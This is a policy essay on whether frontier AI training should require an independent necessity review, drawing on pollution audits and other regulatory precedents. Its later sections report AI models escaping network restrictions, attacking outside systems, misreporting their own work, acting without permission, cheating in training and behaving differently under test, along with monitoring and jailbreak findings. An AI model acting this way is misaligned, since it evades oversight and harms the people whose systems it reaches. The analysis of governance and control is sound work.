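A reviewer who depends on the applicant for income has a reason to approve. The strongest evidence on how to remove that reason comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who cheated could lose their licence. But the plants chose their auditors and typically paid them about 24,000 rupees, less than all the required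 measurements cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
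- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as legal. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, they put 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineering colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

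The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that these plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. It came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, since an honest report was likely to lead to serious punishment only when emissions were far above the limit. Officials threatened closure or cut off the plant's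 power in over 70% of cases when emissions were more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% when they were less than one and a half times the limit.

The plants received the new rules as a package, so the experiment did not measure how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. This is a concern for Gujarat's 2015 reform, which adopted random assignment and fixed fees but, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), still had not introduced the on-site rechecks four years later. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but made no changes.

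The closest thing to a replication comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. 57% of auditors won a second term, which gave them a reason to please the mayor. A 2011 reform replaced the mayors' choice with a lottery, which reached different towns between 2012 and 2015 as the old auditors' terms ran out. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with those still waiting. Debt repayments rose by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because the towns collected more property tax. In 2019 large towns regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

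Italy's results also suggest a limit to choosing reviewers by lottery. Vannutelli found larger improvements where the auditors had more expertise, so if a lottery assigns a novice to a complicated case, the novice's inexperience may offset some of the benefit of independence.

### From measuring pollution to judging need

A pollution reading has a right answer, or close to one, so an engineer can check it by measuring the same chimney ten days later. Nobody can check the need for a pipeline in this way. A regulator could ask a second panel to judge the same application, but when Plous and Herzog did this with American animal research, the two sets of decisions were unrelated. A bonus for agreeing with the second panel would reward reviewers for guessing what their colleagues think.

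The Gujarat results apply better to the factual parts of a claim of need than to its value judgements. An expert can check whether existing pipelines are full, how long a rival pigment lasts outdoors, or whether a narrow AI model can do a task. Random assignment and central payment should make such experts more honest, and a colleague could repeat some of their tests. A minister would still have to decide how much the country should value cheaper gas. The Italian auditors also advised on budgets, so they had to use more judgement than those in Gujarat. Vannutelli could still measure their success against the national government's targets for debt and deficits, whereas many necessity reviews have no agreed target.

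*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat trial to argue that companies should ideally not choose or pay the auditors of their AI systems. The trial reasonably supports this for audits that test a system against a standard. It is much weaker evidence that an independent reviewer would correctly judge whether a company should build the system at all.

### The applicant's own case for the benefits

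In every case in the table, the applicant writes the account of the benefits. The practice is common elsewhere too. Duflo and colleagues quote a former Indian environment minister on his country's environmental assessments: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report." In Denmark, scientists must describe the benefits of animal experiments in their application, and a national council weighs them against the animals' welfare, according to DTU's *Research involving animal experiments*. American pipeline companies gauge demand themselves before they approach FERC, according to *Certificate of Public Convenience Necessity* (2023), a guide from their trade association, INGAA.

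This makes sense because the applicant usually knows the project best. It becomes a problem when nobody else has the time, money or motive to check the applicant's claims.

Regulators have tried to solve this by appointing independent experts, but experts who work mainly from the applicant's file may repeat its mistakes. The EU's socio-economic committee supported the lead chromate permit although some countries had managed without the pigments for years. Experts who are independent of the applicant can also still depend on the regulator. Bremen commissioned its own report on the macaque research, and officials then helped to shape it.

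Public comment works best when someone gains from contradicting the applicant. Rival paint makers told the EU about safer pigments, and an established pipeline company pointed out how little Spire's contract proved. Both had useful information because they competed with the applicants, but a regulator could not simply take their word for the same reason.

Letting opponents question the applicant's witnesses at a hearing would test such claims more directly, but the cases offer little evidence on how well this works. UK ministers can hold a public inquiry into a new use of radiation, but chose not to hold one for the reactors they approved in 2010.

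In both the Spire and lead chromate cases, courts did the most to expose weak claims of benefit. The European Ombudsman notes that the EU courts interpret the conditions for a chemical permit narrowly. But judges mostly examine whether the regulator justified its decision, and they do so afterward, when a pipeline may already be carrying gas.

### Permission or refusal by default

A law can allow an activity unless someone shows that it is harmful, or forbid it unless someone shows that it is needed. American gas law does both. It presumes that gas export terminals should go ahead, but a pipeline application "shall be denied" unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) finds that the public needs the pipeline (Natural Gas Act, quoted in Gocke 2023, *Pipelines and Politics*).

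FERC rejected two of about 400 gas pipelines between 1999 and 2017, according to *FERC, Which Rejected 2 Gas Pipelines Out of 400 Since 1999* (2017), a report by the advocacy site DeSmog. The statute's default is refusal, but a default matters only when the evidence falls short, and for years FERC accepted a contract as enough evidence in almost every case. The default may still have discouraged some companies from applying.

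Independence does not predict refusals either. FERC's commissioners do not work for pipeline companies, and the EU's expert committees do not work for chemical companies, yet both have supported nearly every application. UK ministers belong to a government that may want the project they are reviewing, and they refused one of six radiation practices. Six decisions are too few to rank the reviewers, but they count against the idea that independent reviewers naturally refuse more often.

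The lead chromate case comes closest to testing the effect of the default, meaning which side loses when the evidence is insufficient, because the European Commission decided the same application twice. It first granted a permit, then refused the remaining uses after the courts ruled that uncertainty about alternatives must count against the applicant. The Commission was no more independent the second time. The main change was in the default, although more than five years had also passed.

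The default therefore seems to explain more than the reviewer's independence does, but only when someone enforces it. In the pigment case, a court independent of the Commission enforced it, and the effect on other applications is uncertain. The European Ombudsman later told the Commission to apply the rule that applicants must prove their case, and called its delays and lack of transparency maladministration. The Commission denied that the delays came from leniency towards applicants, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions on authorisation*.

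The default during a delay can matter as much as the burden of proof. Companies that apply in time under REACH gain from delay. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country whose exemption ran out had to persuade the other parties again, and China's exemptions for CFC inhalers shrank between 2010 and 2015 and then ended. The countries voting were also unusually independent, since most of them gained nothing from the exemption, so the treaty's success cannot show whether the default or the voters' independence contributed more.

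## Who decides today whether a frontier model is trained or released

A company in the United States or the European Union can start training a frontier model without anyone's permission. Even if the evidence about the model is poor, training goes ahead unless the company decides otherwise. Outside evaluators, American states and the European Commission now examine parts of the process, but they assess how the company controls risk, not whether the model is needed.

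### The companies' own rules

The leading developers have written policies that tie their safeguards to what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make a known route to severe harm easier, so OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

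As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI finds during training that a model can break into well-defended networks by itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's leaders, recommends which safeguards the model needs. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody has to explain what the model is for or why a less capable one would not be enough.

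OpenAI expects some of the most valuable uses of AI to come from the same scientific abilities that it tracks as dangers. It treats these benefits as a reason to invest in safeguards, so that people can enjoy them safely, but it does not weigh them against the remaining risk of a particular model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk does not rise. This is reasonable if the rival's model has already made the danger unavoidable, but OpenAI would be the one deciding whether it has, and it would benefit from deciding that it has.

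According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal councils at Google DeepMind approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The paper also describes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. That policy sent high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. For some advanced models, it required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to "acceptable levels".

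These policies do allow for not building a model. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that all the policies it compared provided for halting development if the company's safeguards could not manage the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

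Companies are free to weigh a model's benefits in private, and at least some probably do, given what a training run costs. But a company is likely to count its revenue as a benefit and leave out much of the harm to people who never use the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access". These evaluators could follow a model through training instead of testing it shortly before release.

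Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, while non-profit evaluators in planned pilots would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture would not meet that rule because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

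OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will send a team of six for four months to find out whether models could work secretly against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than the one it had proposed.
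- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

All four tasks concern safety. None of the evaluators will ask whether OpenAI should have started the run, and thezvi points out that none will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closer to such checks in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

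Evaluators also have less access than OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

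Disputes over publication started before the work began. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, although both had publicly promised evaluators independence. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones.

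Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

### The accord and the laws

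The American government has mostly asked for information and voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order seeking a month of government access to advanced models before their release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

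On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord does not specify a common auditor or a testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that the accord is not legally enforceable, although its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

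California's SB 53 legally requires large developers (those with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare) to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines for violations, but it does not approve models. *Trust but Verify*, published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers chose this approach because acting too early may fix bad rules in place, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later laws.

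That is a fair reason to start with disclosure. But disclosure will produce evidence about dangers and safeguards, so a later legislature that wanted to judge whether a model was needed would have almost no evidence to work from.

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's report. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* counts Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic backed. In 2025, a California state senator introduced another bill, SB 813, under which the state would have approved private bodies to certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits, but a developer that failed certification could still have released its model.

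The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, so the Commission may hear of a training run before it ends. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. Companies that sign the code promise to go ahead only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report on the model around the time of its release.

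The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that do not comply. This is the strongest public power over frontier models in any of these rules, but it applies only to models on the European market, and the Commission can use it only for breaches of the EU AI Act or serious systemic risk. It could not act against a safe model merely because an existing one would do the same job.

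OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU rules, shows the effect of laws that focus on release. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only when they might get around human oversight.

### Live facial recognition by the police

One part of the AI Act does ask whether a use of AI is necessary. Article 5 bans the police from using AI to identify people in public places as they pass a camera, and then allows exceptions for three purposes:

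- finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack that is a real present or foreseeable threat
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state can use the exceptions only if it passes its own law to allow them, and it may make that law stricter.

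Suppose a man has abducted a nine-year-old girl, and a witness saw them near a city's main station. The police want to compare the faces of everyone who enters the station with photographs of the girl and the man for the next 48 hours. About 100,000 people use the station each day. If the software wrongly matches one face in 20,000, officers will stop about five innocent people a day. (The case and the figures are invented.)

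Searching for an abducted child is a permitted purpose, but the police must also meet other requirements. Under Article 5(2), they may use the system only to confirm the identity of the people they are looking for, so they could not also search the crowd for shoplifters. They must consider how serious, likely and extensive the harm would be if they did not use it. If a witness has already given them the man's address, the cameras add little. They must also consider the consequences for the rights of everyone affected, including the five people whom officers stop and the 100,000 whose faces the software scans. Before using the system, the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it later.

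Under Article 5(3), the police must then send a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, which decides whether to allow the use. It may approve the request only if it is satisfied, on "objective evidence or clear indications", that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the use to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people sought. A judge might therefore allow the use at the two station entrances for 24 hours but refuse it at the shopping centre next door. In EU law the necessity test normally includes whether a less intrusive measure would work, as the EDPS tells officials who draft such measures, so the judge could ask why officers with photographs would not be enough.

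In an urgent case the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they have to stop immediately and delete all the data and results. This rule removes the advantage that Spire gained by building its pipeline while opponents waited for a hearing.

The reviewer here is independent of the applicant, who bears the burden of proof, and a refusal is binding. The Act also requires yearly national reports that include the number of requests and their results, so outsiders should eventually be able to calculate an approval rate.

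The same rule would be hard to apply to a training run. A judge can understand a request to find one child in one station, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, most of them unknown when training starts. The police can also describe the harm of doing nothing fairly precisely. Article 5(3) also does not regulate who may develop the software. As a precedent, it shows only that European legislators have already required an independent finding of necessity, in addition to good safeguards, for one dangerous use of AI.

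The table compares these checks.

| Check | When it applies | Who pays | Who can refuse | Does it ask about need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Before release, and during training for the most dangerous abilities | Company | Company's management | No independent test |
| Embedded evaluators | During training and internal use | Anthropic pays Accenture; non-profits in its planned pilots would pay for themselves | Company only | No |
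| White House accord | During training and deployment | Not set | Company only | No |
| California's SB 53 | By the time of release, with reports on internal use | Company for its assessments, state for enforcement | Company only; state can seek fines | No |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Mainly before and after release | Company for its assessments | Company; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
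| EU AI Act, live facial recognition by police | Before each use, except in emergencies | State | Court or independent authority | Yes |

### Decisions to stop in 2026

Developers halted or delayed frontier models several times in 2026, which shows that stopping is possible despite competition. The companies made each of these decisions themselves.

In the first case, in July, a model trained for very long tasks and used inside OpenAI behaved in ways that the company's tests had not predicted. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

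A larger pause followed OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pause to that attack and to early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. The company said it intended to involve outside organisations in future, but mentioned none that had taken part in this decision.

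On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account. OpenAI's own staff still give the order to stop a research model, but the company has since built a control that can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of that order.

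Later that month OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

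Of these decisions, only Anthropic's concerned pretraining. The company delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch.

OpenAI's reasons for waiting were all about safety. Those reasons were sufficient, and it did not conclude that a model was unnecessary. Outsiders mostly became involved afterwards. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

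A voluntary pause also doesn't commit anyone to pausing next time. Keutsch gave up the Harvard balloon experiment, so the university never had to rule on it, and OpenAI's pauses likewise set no standard that an outsider could enforce. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules.

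### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft already write safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it cannot yet write one as rigorous for an AI model.

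A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "continuing this run poses an acceptable risk", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. OpenAI's guidelines suggest what those might be for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of them:

- The training did not reward cheating, because staff and AI agents cleaned the tasks and penalised models that exploited them.
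- The model cannot escape, because earlier versions of it attacked the test environment and engineers closed the gaps they found.
- Monitors would notice bad behaviour, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.
- Investigators could reconstruct an incident, because the records of what the agents did cannot be altered.

Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may then behave well only during the test. They would set a level of awareness at which they would block the run.

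The proposal would make it harder to start training carelessly and would cover dangers that a review at release would miss. However, it applies only to reinforcement learning, so the company would already have paid for pretraining before anyone wrote the case. The developer would also write the case itself. OpenAI said in November that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Its advisory group and a board committee may review the results.

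Even a perfect safety case would not show that a training run is needed. Suppose two runs have the same computers, safeguards and 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe. One is expected to produce a model that finds new antibiotics, and the other a model that writes slightly more persuasive advertisements. The same safety case would serve for both, because none of its claims is about what the model is for. It also would not cover whether a narrow model could find the antibiotics at a fiftieth of the risk.

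A limit on "acceptable" risk already takes some account of benefit, because whoever sets it must have some idea of what AI is worth. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and few people would accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe in return for nothing. But they set the limit once, for frontier models in general, and every later run that meets it relies on that judgement, however little benefit the run offers. In radiation protection, by contrast, each new class of practice must first be justified separately.

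OpenAI has come close to addressing whether the most advanced systems are necessary. In September it said that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that they regard this as a decision for society.

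In practice, OpenAI proposed another safety review. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each capability limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they can still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. No existing body could make the democratic choice the company refers to.

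### Evaluators without a veto

The outside evaluators can criticise a model but cannot stop its training or release. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, makes the fullest argument for such reviewers. The auditors it proposes would examine the whole company, including its computers, internal use of models and decision-making, and would report to its board and executives and sometimes to regulators. Insurers, investors and customers could act on the results, and governments could refuse to buy from a company without a good audit. A bad report might therefore cost a developer a lot of money even if the auditor had no power over the model.

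Evaluators' tests are also not yet good enough to justify giving them a veto. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave outside the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of confidence in an audit, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the lowest is the best that evaluators achieve today. An evaluator who had to approve or refuse on such evidence would often be guessing. As long as access is voluntary, a company that feared a refusal might also show evaluators less.

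OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the weakness of this arrangement. In six hours of expert work, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a way around all the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that such tests have limited use if the company has no duty to heed the results, and that no developer should make the final decision about its own model.

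The April release of GPT-5.5 shows that an evaluator can find a serious fault and still have no way to delay the release until someone has checked the fix. OpenAI's fix may have worked, and the release does not show that the model was dangerous. Still, a much weaker power than a veto, such as the right to a week of further testing, would have helped.

The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that reports can be enough if somebody else acts on them. Honest auditors there reduced emissions mainly at plants the regulator was likely to close. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluators have no such regulator behind them in the United States. In Europe they have the Commission, but only for models on the European market. Buyers and insurers can also apply some pressure, but a customer who wants the most capable model may not care much about an unfavourable report, and neither buyers nor insurers can do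 anything about a model the company uses only internally.

The case for a veto on safety grounds will grow stronger as tests improve. Such a veto would not let evaluators decide whether a model is needed, because they have neither the expertise nor the instructions to judge that. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory outside tests and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models, as The Decoder reported. He compared it to the American aviation regulator, which decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly but leaves airlines to decide whether it is needed.

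## What a necessity review of AI development would look like

Under most of the best-known proposals for stopping AI projects, a reviewer would decide only whether the model is safe enough, as an aviation regulator does with aircraft. None of the proposals would have a reviewer decide whether a training run is needed.

### The nearest proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. It has more than 71,000 signatures. The scientists would judge whether it is safe, while the public could withhold support for any reason, including a belief that superintelligence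 is unnecessary. The statement does not explain who would measure public support or lift the ban.

The signatories describe the statement differently. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and argues that controllable tools would bring AI's benefits more safely. His argument is about alternatives, although the statement would not make the ban depend on them.

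The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5% supported today's unregulated development, but someone can want regulation without opposing superintelligence.

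The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control, deception of its operators or a threat to critical infrastructure. The definition also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, so the testers would consider more than accidents and misuse, but they would not consider benefits.

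A developer that did not take part, or did not hand over its code, data or model on request, could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the test results. The ban on deployment covers only access for people outside the company. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. The U.S. Congress had not enacted the bill by February 2026.

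*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting earlier, with the training run. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval. If regulators were not confident that the risks were low enough, the run should not take place. The developer would therefore have to show that the run is acceptably safe, but not that it is necessary.

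Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want society to set "intolerable risk thresholds" and refuse releases that cross them. Governments, academics and civil society groups would help choose the thresholds, which would cover dangers ranging from biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. The reviewer would ask whether a model, given its safeguards, poses a risk that nobody should tolerate. The model's usefulness would not affect whether it passed.

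The computer scientist Timnit Gebru comes closer to asking about need. Esquibel and Boyd report in *Why we do not need to reinvent the wheel* that she wants organisations to prove both benefit and the absence of harm in advance. In Marketplace's *Timnit Gebru envisions a future for smart ethical AI*, she herself asks only for a rule that would make companies prove a technology harmless before deployment. She defends the same idea in Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* by comparing AI with food, toys, cars and medicine. This is a demanding safety test, but a harmless product could pass it even if it were useless.

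Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022) describes a talk in which Gebru questioned the need for general models. She compared AI development to building a tank, selling it, and only then asking whether farmers could use it. "Let's not build a tank in the first place," she said. She would start from a particular community's problem and build a system to solve it. A reviewer who followed this approach would check whether an alternative could solve the problem, and general models would often fail that test. Gebru did not describe a body or a procedure for applying it.

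In radiation protection, justification means showing that benefits outweigh harms. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) use the word differently in *From Transparency to Justification*. They propose that high-risk models be presumptively unlawful until their developers justify them, but developers would only have to show that a model is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. Prainsack and Forgó describe the lack of a benefit test in the title of their 2024 article on the EU's rules, *New AI Regulation in the EU Seeks to Reduce Risk Without Assessing Public Benefit* (cited in Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024).

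In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about control, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to state publicly who inside it can stop a project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An independent body of five to seven people would judge the answers. An acceptable answer would include a named person, a date, and a number that others can measure. It would also include either a way of stopping that someone has used or tested, or an admission that no one has used or tested one. The body would publish its judgements but would not inspect models and could not stop anything.

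Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a separate supervisor inside each company with the power to halt training runs above a set amount of computing, releases above a set level of capability, and AI agents about to leave their test environment. They would create this power by contract at first and later by law. They stress that they are not asking anyone to slow down. The supervisor could stop dangerous runs but would have no instruction to stop a run just because it was unnecessary.

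### An illustrative procedure

The procedure in the table is only an illustration. It combines parts of the earlier cases, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

| Step | Rule | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developers report all large planned runs. A run needs permission if it would push the total computing used on a model since its last permit over a limit, or is meant to reach a set level of capability. The board can call in other runs and must audit a random sample. | EU AI Act; US Senate bill on risky research; 2026 US pathogen policy |
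| Application | The developer names up to five main uses, in terms that an outsider can test, and describes what would happen without the run. It adds a safety case. | EU data protection checklist; OpenAI's proposal |
| Alternatives | The review covers an existing model, a smaller or narrower one, a later run and restricted deployment. An alternative counts if it brings most of the benefit at clearly lower risk. Outsiders can suggest others. | Lead chromate rulings; 2022 pathogen draft; REACH |
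| Panel | Experts chosen by lot and paid from a common fund check the claims. An independent board decides within 90 days. | Gujarat audits; US Senate bill; 2026 US pathogen policy |
| Decision | The board approves the run, approves it with limits, postpones it or refuses it. The applicant loses if the evidence on alternatives is insufficient. | REACH and the lead chromate rulings |
| Expiry | The permit ends after a year, or earlier if the run reaches its approved size. | REACH; Montreal Protocol |
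| Appeal | The applicant or an objector can go to court. The run waits for the ruling. | Lessons of the Spire pipeline |
| Later check | A year after deployment, different experts compare the claimed benefits with the results and publish what they find. | EU reviews of finished animal experiments |

Suppose a company wants to train a general model with four times the computing power used for its current one. (The example and its figures are invented.) In its first application, the company gives its aim as "staying at the frontier", and the board's staff return the application because only the proposed run could achieve that aim. In its second, the company gives the main use as finding security flaws in the software of hospitals and water companies, so that engineers can fix them before criminals exploit them. The current model found 600 of 1,000 known flaws in a trial, and the company expects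 the new one to find 900.

An expert chosen at random repeats the trial with the current model but lets it search ten times as long. The model finds 800, so it can already do most of the work.

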